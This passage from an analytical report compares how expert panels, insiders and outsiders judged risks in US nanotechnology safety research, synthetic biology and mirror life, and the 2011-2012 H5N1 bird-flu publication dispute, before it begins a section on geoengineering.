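| Goals | Specific results to achieve | A list of research needs, not goals |
| State of science | What is already known about harm and how to manage it | A comparison with the projects of 2006 instead |
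| Road map | A plan of action with dates | Diagrams of timing, but no plan |
| Evaluation | Milestones, and someone to measure progress | No measures of progress |
| Review | A way to revise the strategy as findings arrive | No mechanism for reviewing the funded research |
| Resources | Enough money and trained people | No estimate of either, "a major deficiency" |
| Mechanisms | The best ways to organise and coordinate the work | Good coordination, but no authority over agencies' budgets |
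| Accountability | Named people answerable for results, and a role for outsiders | Lead agencies, but nobody answerable for failure |

The panel concluded that the document was not a risk research strategy. It praised the cooperation between 18 agencies and thought the five categories covered the right topics. But it called the use of the 2006 inventory "highly misleading", because most of the projects listed dealt with basic nanoscience or new applications. It also questioned particular priorities. For example, the officials had called new ways of measuring particles' surface area critical, but then put off the research for ten years.

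The panel blamed these faults partly on the agencies that had written the strategy. It argued that agencies have a "vested interest in justifying the applicability of current efforts" and tend to plan research around the staff and equipment they have instead of what the public needs. The panel also noted that the initiative had to promote nanotechnology as well as ensure its safety, which could look like a conflict of interest. It recommended that Congress consider the precedent of 1974, when lawmakers broke up the Atomic Energy Commission to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation.

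Campaigners and witnesses with commercial interests made similar complaints. An official of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, thought the agencies had cobbled together a list of projects to look like a strategy, and a representative of Consumers Union called the plan a laundry list. Terry Medley of the chemical company DuPont asked who would have the authority to change the plan. William Gulledge of the American Chemistry Council wanted a broad view from the top, not just a collection of each agency's priorities. Companies that sell nanomaterials have good reason to want this, since unanswered safety questions can frighten customers and regulators.

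### The programme's rebuttal

The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office replied within a month. Its *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009) listed five broad factual errors and three pages of small corrections, including one for a missing bracket.

The office objected first to the claim that nobody had evaluated the state of the science. The 2006 document had evaluated it in all five categories, and the 2008 strategy built on that work. The office argued that the panel could call the evaluation inadequate but could not deny that it existed.

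The second objection was to the panel's remark that the agencies had written the strategy in a "federal vacuum", with essentially no outside input. The office listed technical workshops from 2003 to 2005, a joint list of research needs from the semiconductor and chemical industries, a public meeting in January 2007 followed by months of written comments, and a 2007 draft published for comment. Individual agencies had held further meetings. Given this record, "essentially no" seems an exaggeration. The panel acknowledged the public comments but wanted outsiders to help develop the strategy, and nothing on the office's list gave them quite that role.

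The office also denied that existing projects had shaped the priorities, pointing out that it had published the priorities before the 2006 project data were available. It defended the medical projects by saying that they included safety testing and that it had counted only a small part of their budgets. Finally, it complained that the panel had overlooked the science council's favourable review.

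The panel conceded that last point. The final text's opening chapter, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the Genesis of the Environmental, Health, and Safety Strategy*, cites the council's review in a footnote but doesn't mention that the review was favourable. The panel corrected the initiative's founding date but kept the phrase "federal vacuum" and its overall verdict.

The office's best argument was that the panel had gone beyond its remit. The office had asked whether the research needs, priorities and timing were appropriate, how the strategy compared with similar documents elsewhere, and whether it properly described collaboration with outside bodies. It had not asked about budgets, accountability or the structure of the initiative. It said that detailed plans and milestones belonged to the individual agencies, whose money comes from Congress, and that the panel had therefore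 faulted a broad strategy for not being an implementation plan.

This complaint has considerable merit. The working group could not have promised money it did not control, and the panel conceded that the initiative's structure made an authoritative strategy "extraordinarily difficult". But a document that leaves out money and responsibility is of limited use as a strategy, whatever its intended purpose. The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (February 2009) repeated the complaint but also promised to work with outside groups on "a clear implementation plan".

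### Why the verdicts differed

The auditors and the Research Council reached different conclusions mostly because they used different standards. The auditors examined a process before it had produced a strategy, while the Research Council compared the finished document with a demanding list of criteria. Their detailed findings are compatible. Both praised coordination between agencies, and both thought officials had counted too many projects as risk research.

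The disagreement between the Research Council and the science council is harder to explain this way, because both had read the strategy. The science council thought its analysis of gaps was thorough, while the Research Council thought it was seriously flawed. Composition probably did matter here, because the science council had few members who could judge toxicology and the Research Council had many. But Marburger's responsibility for the programme could have produced the same disagreement, and that kind of conflict of interest is different from a general stake in nanotechnology.

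The panel's composition also influenced its criteria. The Research Council panel drew its nine elements partly from British and European practice, including the follow-up to the 2004 inquiry, and partly from earlier papers on research needs. Six of its 15 members had co-written at least one of those papers. Some had also criticised the programme publicly. Maynard (2008) told Congress in April, during the review, that nanotechnology needed clear leadership from the top. Balbus had helped Denison prepare his 2007 answers, which recommended the same Atomic Energy Commission precedent that the panel later endorsed. Denison and a DuPont scientist were among the ten outside reviewers of the panel's draft. A panel with the same mix of professions but fewer established critics might have been less critical.

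Even so, all 15 members signed the report, including people who made nanomaterials for a living. Bawendi and Ratner had not written any of the papers on which the yardstick was based. The verdict did not threaten to restrict their research, and scientists seldom object to calling for more research. It did carry some risk for them, though, because the strategy had warned against filling gaps in safety research "at the cost of broad-based fundamental research", which the panel called a false choice. These practitioners had no stake in the strategy itself, despite their stake in the field, and that seems to have left them free to criticise it.

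Politics can explain only part of the difference. Bart Gordon, the Democrat who chaired the House science committee, cited the report in support of his bill to require a safety research plan and make a White House official responsible for it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nano Safety Research Plan Questioned* (2008). But the House had already passed the bill once when the report appeared. The auditors also worked for Congress, yet their criticism was fairly mild. The coordination office still disagreed with the panel in its February statement, after President Obama had replaced President Bush.

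The programme under review paid for the harshest of the three reviews. The panel was probably free to be this critical because the Research Council, rather than the programme, chose its members and controlled the text.

### The next strategy

The working group published a draft of a new strategy in 2010, after workshops and consultations with people outside government. The final version was the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Research Strategy* (2011).

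A second National Research Council panel, requested by the Environmental Protection Agency, examined the draft in *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012). It found that the officials had substantially updated the strategy, partly in response to the 2009 review. They had added principles for choosing which nanomaterials to study first, producing reliable data, and linking research to the needs of risk assessment. They had also begun to set out how the agencies would carry out the work together.

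But the panel still saw no overall strategy that set priorities, included people outside the government and made anyone accountable for delivering answers on time. It thought researchers' interests and assumptions still drove much of the work. Its verdict was not fully independent of the earlier one, because it adopted the same nine elements and Maynard sat on both panels. Money was no longer the most obvious problem, as the President requested $123.5 million for this research for 2012, compared with the $34.8 million the government had spent in 2005.

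## Synthetic biology, 2006–2026: practitioners' declarations and outside reviews

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things. Its practitioners design stretches of DNA, or whole genomes, and put them into cells to give the cells new abilities. One early success was a yeast that makes a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin. The field grew out of gene splicing, whose hazards the Asilomar conference had assessed in 1975. Gene splicers usually needed a sample of the organism whose genes they wanted, but by the early 2000s a researcher could send a sequence to a company over the internet and receive the DNA by post.

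Mail-order DNA was cheap and saved laboratories a lot of work, but a customer might order hazardous genes without the usual review of the experiment by a university committee or government agency. This concern was plausible because in 2005 American government scientists had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918.

### Berkeley, 2006

Synthetic biologists held their second international conference in Berkeley, California, from 20 to 22 May 2006. Practitioners led the meeting and spent most of it on their latest results, but the 300 or more participants also included lawyers, bioethicists, economists, anthropologists, government representatives and members of public interest groups. On the third day, participants discussed safety and security, public perceptions, ownership, and how the community should organise itself.

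A week later the drafters released OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006) for public comment. They cited a *New Scientist* investigation that found only five of twelve DNA suppliers systematically checked their orders for hazardous sequences. The available screening software raised too many false alarms for large suppliers to use. The drafters concluded that DNA synthesis, as companies then practised it, was "likely to eventually facilitate the production of threats" to human health and the environment.

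The practitioners proposed four resolutions. An open working group would develop better screening software and make it freely available. All commercial suppliers would adopt the best screening methods and check both their customers and the sequences ordered, and researchers should avoid suppliers that did not systematically check orders. Scientists and engineers would keep discussing biological security and "biological justice". All stakeholders would discuss options for governing the field, including self-governance.

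The practitioners thought misuse likely in time and existing controls inadequate, but the remedies they proposed were voluntary and put most of the burden on the companies that sold them DNA. According to ETC Group's *Synthetic Biology* (2006), the proposals circulating before the conference had included a hotline for safety concerns and an ethical duty to investigate and report dubious experiments. These would have applied to the researchers themselves, but neither is among the four resolutions. The drafters planned to ask participants for signatures only after the comment period, so the text does not show how many of the 300 agreed with it.

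### The open letter

On 19 May, before the conference began, 38 organisations, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, and trade unionists' and farmers' groups, released the letter reproduced in Sciences Citoyennes' *An Open Letter from Social Movements and other Civil Society Organizations* (2006). They had heard that participants would vote on a scheme of voluntary self-regulation, and asked the participants to withdraw it. They believed the Asilomar conference had pre-empted public debate and delayed government regulation, and that the Berkeley conference would do the same.

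The groups agreed that the scientists were "justifiably concerned about certain risks", and mostly disputed who should deal with those risks. They wanted governments to set mandatory rules, and they wanted the debate to cover ownership, livelihoods and human rights as well as safety. Sue Mayer, the director of GeneWatch UK, said in ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006) that scientists creating new life forms could not act as "judge and jury". ETC also accused the scientists of having a financial interest, claiming that most of the field's scientific leaders had founded their own companies.

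The conference proposals dealt mainly with deliberate misuse by strangers. Jim Thomas of ETC thought the scientists were naively overlooking the chance that members of their own community would fail to control or predict what they made. This was a reasonable criticism of an insider panel, because people find it easier to imagine a criminal misusing their work than to imagine making a terrible mistake themselves.

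The declaration's drafters seem to have heard some of the criticism. Their fourth resolution called for "inclusive governance options", and a footnote on biological justice cited a book by Brian Tokar, whose institute had signed the open letter. But they proposed no mandatory regulation.

### The bioethics commission, 2010

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had made a bacterial genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of another species, and that the cell then reproduced. Some headlines said that scientists had created life. President Obama asked his new bioethics commission to report on the whole field within six months.

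*New Directions* (2010), the report of the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, lists 13 members. The chair, Amy Gutmann, was a political scientist and president of the University of Pennsylvania, and the vice-chair, James Wagner, was president of Emory University. The other members included philosophers, lawyers, several physicians, a nurse who headed a bioethics department, a member of a patients' foundation and a Harvard geneticist, Raju Kucherlapati. None held a post in synthetic biology, so this was an outsider panel. It was not wholly detached, because the chair and vice-chair ran research universities and three members worked for the federal government, which funded much of the research. The panel had no ecologist, an odd omission given that it had to consider the release of new organisms.

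The commission held three public meetings and heard from nearly three dozen invited experts, including Thomas of ETC. It concluded that Venter's team had not created life, since they had copied most of an existing genome and needed a living cell to put it in. It judged that the field was capable of "limited achievements posing limited risks", and found no reason for additional federal regulations or a moratorium at that time.

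Instead it recommended "prudent vigilance", which means assessing benefits and risks before and after a project begins and limiting a technology's use when necessary. It also called for "regulatory parsimony", meaning only as much oversight as needed. The 18 recommendations included a review of the field coordinated from the president's office and a reasonable risk assessment before anyone released a synthetic organism outdoors.

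The outsiders were therefore more reassuring in 2010 than the practitioners had been in 2006. One explanation is that the Berkeley drafters examined a particular weakness, the sale of DNA without checks, while the commission judged an entire field, most of which was harmless. The commission's remit also favoured approval. Gutmann (2011) recounts in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* that the president wanted to ensure that America "reaps the benefits of this developing field". She described the commission's test as whether synthetic biology raised concerns so novel or serious that it needed special restrictions at that time. A young field that has produced few organisms will usually pass such a test.

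In the headline of its press release, the commission called for "enhanced federal oversight", while the headline in *The New York Times* reported a green light. The Biotechnology Industry Organization welcomed the recommendations. Fifty-eight environmental, public interest and religious groups called them deeply flawed, according to GMWatch's *U.S. Presidential Commission's recommendations on synthetic biology* (2010). The groups complained that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, neglected environmental risks and relied on self-regulation. They also thought it trusted too much in "suicide genes", which are supposed to kill an organism that escapes.

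Gutmann replied that critics had mistaken vigilance for a free pass. She rejected both progress without limits and an extreme precaution that would block a technology until all its possible risks were known and neutralised. The 58 groups wanted something less strict than that, a moratorium on releasing and selling synthetic organisms until the effects had been seriously studied, which would have let laboratory research continue. In practice, the two sides disagreed about what a developer should have to show before an organism left the laboratory, and whether existing agencies could be trusted to require it.

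In March 2012 the campaigners set out their alternative. Friends of the Earth's *New declaration calls for precautionary oversight* (2012) reported that 111 organisations supported it. The seven principles, published in Friends of the Earth's *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, included regulations specific to the field, liability for manufacturers and public participation in decisions. Their version of the precautionary principle placed the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity. The campaigners repeated the call for a moratorium on release and commercial use, and wanted a ban on using synthetic biology to alter the human genome. *Carefully Precautionary about Synthetic Biology?*, an essay by bioethicists at The Hastings Center, called the principles helpful in many ways, particularly for raising environmental and social questions that needed more thought.

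The commission and the campaigners were both outsiders, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Few organisations would join a coalition on synthetic biology unless they were concerned about it, and presidents rarely appoint commissioners who are likely to recommend shutting down a promising industry.

Both also largely treated synthetic biology as a single technology. Cummings and Kuzma (2017), in *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, instead asked a mixed panel to rate four specific applications, such as engineered microbes for mining and the revival of the extinct passenger pigeon. They tried to balance the panel by discipline, employer and attitude to the technology, and 35 people completed the survey. How controllable and familiar an application seemed was important to its overall rating. Mirror bacteria, which alarmed the field next, would rate poorly on both.

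### The mirror bacteria warning, 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids that make up its proteins are left-handed. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built only from reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who studied the question in 2024 thought it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

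Some researchers had been trying to build mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million together, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). People had raised the danger long before, but nobody had worked through the risks in detail. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, cites a 1992 letter in *Science* which pointed out that mirror life would resist attack from normal life, and a similar comment in *WIRED* in 2010.

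In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for mirror organisms not to be made. Two of its 38 signatories had Nobel prizes. The signatories also included Craig Venter and John Glass, from the institute whose synthetic genome had led to the 2010 commission, and Drew Endy, who had collected comments on the Berkeley declaration. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had once hoped to help create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, and other signatories had received money from the 2019 grants. The rest of the group included immunologists, ecologists, evolutionary biologists, specialists in plant disease and biosecurity experts. The panel was therefore mixed, although no government or academy had appointed it and no campaign groups took part.

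The group argued that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria, depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. A mirror bacterium might escape many of these defences, infect a wide range of species and spread like an invasive plant. The group admitted that its analysis was uncertain, but could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It did not trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and somebody could later remove any safeguards built into the organism. It also saw little benefit in creating a mirror bacterium, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one.

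The signatories recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Asilomar's participants had let most of their research resume behind barriers, whereas this group wanted to rule out a whole goal of the field, even behind barriers. The group had in effect adopted the campaigners' burden of proof, and on mirror biology it was stricter than the campaigners had been. Their 2012 principles mention "mirror biology" only as an unproven way of containing organisms, which nobody should test outside the laboratory.

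The practitioners gave up little current work. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and the group wanted research on mirror molecules and most research on synthetic cells to continue. One signatory, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. Still, some practitioners gave up a goal they had pursued for years, and they had no obvious financial gain from warning people about it.

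Most of the group had been sceptical at first. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, enthusiasm for mirror bacteria began to fade when synthetic biologists discussed them with scientists in other fields. People who knew about immunity and ecology made the synthetic biologists more worried, whereas at Asilomar the expert on epidemics had thought the molecular biologists too worried. In both cases, scientists from other fields seem to have contributed knowledge that the biologists doing the engineering lacked.

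### Replies and reviews, 2025–2026

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, called the warning about mirror life "a role model of responsible science", ZME Science reported. Others were less convinced. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in 2026 (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*) that the evidence that mirror organisms would evade immune systems was not strong. Short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and he expected several common antibiotics to work against the organisms. He thought they would probably be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. Asimov Press noted that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report behind the warning.

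Perrin's objection matters because the signatories' argument rests entirely on predictions about an organism that does not exist. But his objection would have to hold for many species to remove the concern, because the signatories also worried about plants, insects and ecosystems that nobody can treat with antibiotics.

Several bodies examined the subject over the next two years. A British government roundtable met in January 2025, and its advice note, *Mirror life* (2025), asked policymakers to distinguish between mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce itself. Participants feared that a ban on everything called "mirror life" would stop useful work on medicines and materials. Two American universities hosted a meeting of more than 125 people. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), they considered how governance and public dialogue might develop alongside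 the science "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur", the question on which the 38 scientists had taken their strongest position.

The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025. Its purpose was discussion, so the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records no consensus. Speakers generally saw large benefits and few risks in mirror molecules. Their views varied on whether mirror cells would threaten natural environments, and one stressed that significant evidence was lacking. Smith, who had signed the 2024 warning, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism.

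International bodies were more alarmed. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and had few foreseeable benefits. A month later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The board, which advises the UN secretary-general, wanted a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could make such an organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, urged the United States to start on legislation and treaties because they take so long.

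These reviews are less independent of the original warning than they look. Eleven of its authors formed the advisory committee of a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the National Academies workshop and helped pay for the meeting of 125. One of RAND's authors, Matthew Nicotra, had signed the warning. The WHO document relies heavily on the 2024 article and repeats some of its phrases. Agreement among these reviews therefore adds less confidence than agreement among the same number of separate investigations would. But the workshop produced the most open disagreement, so the fund's sponsorship did not dictate what people said.

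By 2026 few people were defending the creation of mirror bacteria, and no research group was known to be working on it. Scientists still disagreed about how far short of a living cell to stop. Some thought that making the more complex mirror components would bring mirror life closer for little benefit, while others wanted them as research tools. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed starting with a global moratorium on research that explicitly aims to create mirror cells and leaving the harder cases to international conferences. His organisation was offering grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. These experiments could test Perrin's objection without anyone making a mirror bacterium.

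## Bird flu research, 2011–2012: two panels on the same two papers

The synthetic biologists who met at Berkeley in 2006 worried that a stranger might order dangerous DNA. Five years later the worry was that a stranger might follow a published paper. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led separate teams that had made H5N1 bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. (The true rate may be lower, because the count misses infected people who never see a doctor.)

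Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. An American biosecurity board and a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) each considered whether the journals should publish in full, and gave opposite answers within three months. The board then reversed itself with nearly the same members, so the case also shows how much a panel's judgment can change without a large change in membership.

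### The biosecurity board

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) after someone posted anthrax spores to public figures in 2001. The board advises on dual-use research, which is legitimate research that others could misuse to cause harm. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists 22 voting members, few of whom specialised in influenza. About half were microbiologists or molecular geneticists. The rest included a retired judge, a retired air force general, a company lawyer, veterinarians, a plant pathologist, public health specialists and the head of a biodefence laboratory.

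The board was not independent of the research it was judging, because the NIH managed the board, had funded both studies, and also funded some of the board's members. In 2006 an NIH panel on research priorities had asked for experiments on how bird flu could start spreading between people. Robert Webster, an influenza virologist on that panel, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". The practitioners at Berkeley in 2006 did the opposite, attending to dual-use concerns but overlooking safety, so insiders do not always overlook the same hazard.

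Eight board members received the papers by courier on 12 October 2011, with orders to destroy them after reading. Over the next five and a half weeks, the whole board discussed them in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. The board's job was to assess the risks and benefits of communicating the results, not to judge whether the experiments should have been done.

The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Approved scientists and health officials would get the full versions. The board had never recommended such a restriction before, and in 2005 it had cleared two papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus.

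Board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the potential harm from publishing in full was unusually large and outweighed the benefits. They believed the world needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but could learn this without the details. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of withholding data until he became convinced that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Also in January, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind.

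### Geneva, February 2012

The WHO meeting took place on 16 and 17 February. WHO limited invitations to people who were directly involved in the two studies or knew about them, their oversight or the possible release of their results, according to the announcement reproduced on the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* page. This rule made a panel of insiders almost certain. WHO also invited representatives of countries where the virus was circulating.

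The list of 22 names in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO releases list of participants* (2012) looks something like a meeting of colleagues. It includes Fouchier, Kawaoka and the head of Fouchier's institute; Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had paid for the work; six directors of WHO's collaborating centres on influenza; and an editor from each journal. Health officials came from Indonesia and Vietnam. Jerome Singh, from South Africa, was the only participant whose post was in ethics and health law. Paul Keim, the American board's acting chair, was its only voting member on the list.

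WHO told participants to leave the wider debate for later and find practical answers to two questions: who should have access to the findings, and what should be done with the viruses. The participants read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security and heard from both lead researchers. The American board had also read the full papers and spoken to them, but the Geneva group saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. It also learned that the new viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone before.

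The group preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety, because it thought the details would help health services watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. It rejected partial publication as unworkable because nobody had a system for sending the missing details to the right people in many countries while keeping them secret, and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work them out anyway. Keim and Fauci did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

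The participants also called the concerns about safety and misuse "important and valid". They wanted an urgent review of the conditions for further work on the modified viruses, and extended the pause on that work until authorities had settled those conditions. So the insiders opposed restricting what their colleagues could publish, but accepted a temporary restriction on their laboratory work. The review produced little. In July WHO issued a single page, mostly telling laboratories to follow existing guidelines and get their governments' permission, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* (2012).

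David Fidler, a professor of international law at Indiana University, wrote in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* that the meeting had not represented the full range of views and seemed to have changed nobody's mind about the risks and benefits. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society, not for experts "who have a horse in the race". He pointed out that WHO had its own reason to dislike secrecy. After years of argument, its member states had just agreed to share flu viruses and the benefits of studying them, and countries that supplied samples might resent losing access to the results.

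### The reversal, March 2012

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met at the NIH on 29 and 30 March to judge the new versions. Members read them for two hours, questioned both researchers, and received a classified security briefing and the unpublished field data. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

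The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, and that the information might improve surveillance of the virus. It also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation. But the minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse them, and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of them soon. Both sides wanted better rules for such research and a secure way to share sensitive results.

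The health secretary and the NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, sent the NIH a six-page letter on 12 April that soon leaked. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises it in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own centre publishes. Osterholm wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how hard the experiments would be to repeat did the same sort of research. Nobody from front-line surveillance tested the claim that the data would help them. He called the security briefing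 one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge, who had also voted no, said his points were valid.

660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reported that Amy Patterson, the NIH official who ran the board, denied there was any "right answer" that officials had tried to steer it towards. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and not commented on it, that a WHO official and an agriculture official had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She added that the board consisted of impartial experts who could judge the technical question themselves.

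Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom the NIH did not invite, according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Patterson said the NIH had received no suggestions from him. Patterson's reply on the agenda is fair, but it does not answer Osterholm's strongest criticism. A panel with a broad membership can still hear mostly from insiders, and few of the board's members knew influenza research well enough to challenge the specialists.

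### Why the answers differed

Panel membership is a plausible explanation for the disagreement in February. Most of the Geneva participants worked on influenza, and the two known to have opposed full publication, Keim and Fauci, heard the same presentations as everyone else. But both came from bodies that had already taken a public position, so their dissent is a poor test of that explanation. Fauci's dissent also contradicts a simple theory of self-interest, since his institute had funded the research.

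The board's membership had barely changed by March, so it cannot explain the reversal that month. New facts explain part of it. The board had treated the two papers alike in 2011, but by March even Osterholm was willing to publish Kawaoka's, which involved a less virulent virus. The new facts settled much less about Fouchier's paper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted no, said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less dangerous, and Keim reported that even those who voted yes were uneasy.

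The failure of partial publication probably mattered more. Collins told the board that export controls and freedom of information laws would make it impossible to set up a system for sharing the details quickly. Members who had unanimously preferred a middle course now had to choose between publishing everything and nothing. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

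The Geneva panel's composition may have mattered because its members ran the laboratories that would have had to exchange the secret details. They were well placed to see that the board's plan would fail, since it called for a distribution system that did not exist.

The funder's influence is harder to assess. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the risk of offending the NIH had crossed his mind, but said he had voted for publication as his conscience dictated. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Osterholm's own centre housed one of the influenza research centres in a network run by Fauci's institute, but he voted against publication. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, and giving the agency that had funded a study only a limited part in discussing it.

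### Who reviews such research

On the first day of the March meeting, the government published a policy requiring federal agencies to screen the research they funded for dual-use risks. Keim objected that it did not require review by disinterested people. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the researchers ended their own pause after a year. In February 2013 the US health department began reviewing certain H5N1 proposals above the level of the funding agency, to reduce conflicts of interest. The review was only partly independent, because the NIH belongs to that department. One condition was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature, since otherwise the research might create the danger it was meant to counter.

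After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. New review rules followed in 2017, and a broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, an executive order required officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

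The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It treats some research as too dangerous to do anywhere, whatever its benefits. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work, which enhances biological agents in hazardous ways, and restricts some research abroad. It also provides for "independent, top-down assessments" of certain projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, whereas this policy starts from the possible consequences of the research.

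### How much reviewers disagree

Independent reviewers may still disagree widely. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) describes a study by researchers at Stanford and the iGEM Foundation, which runs a student competition in synthetic biology. They asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four past student projects each, and between 8 and 11 reviewers rated each project. On two projects, the ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. Two randomly chosen reviewers agreed on only about 60% of the eight possible precautions.

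The same researchers also surveyed 49 synthetic biology students. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students'. Across both groups, people who were more familiar with a project's topic, or more excited about it, did not rate its risks significantly lower. This is some evidence against the idea that enthusiasm for a field makes people underestimate its risks, although the sample was small.

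American research institutions must use at least five people to review dual-use work. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on disease-carrying insects thought it should stop. If a quarter of all reviewers agree with them, the chance that a random group of five includes nobody who does is 0.75⁵, or 24%. For another project, which one of eight experts would have stopped, the chance is 51%. These figures rest on one or two people's opinions, and the experts assessed borderline cases alone, without the discussion that might have brought their views closer together.

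The same arithmetic applies to the board's vote on Fouchier's paper. If the NIH had picked five of the 18 voting members at random, and each had voted as they did in March, a majority of the five would have opposed publication about 18% of the time. About 9% of the time, none of the five would have opposed it. Two small panels drawn from the same pool can therefore reach opposite verdicts by chance.

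## Geoengineering, 2009–2026: academies, researchers and outside reviewers

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's climate to counteract global warming. Some methods would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others, known as solar geoengineering, would reflect slightly more sunlight into space, and these cause most of the alarm. The leading proposal is to imitate large volcanic eruptions by using aircraft or balloons to spread tiny particles, such as sulphates, in the stratosphere. The idea dates from the 1960s but attracted little research until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for it in 2006, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* in Physics Today.

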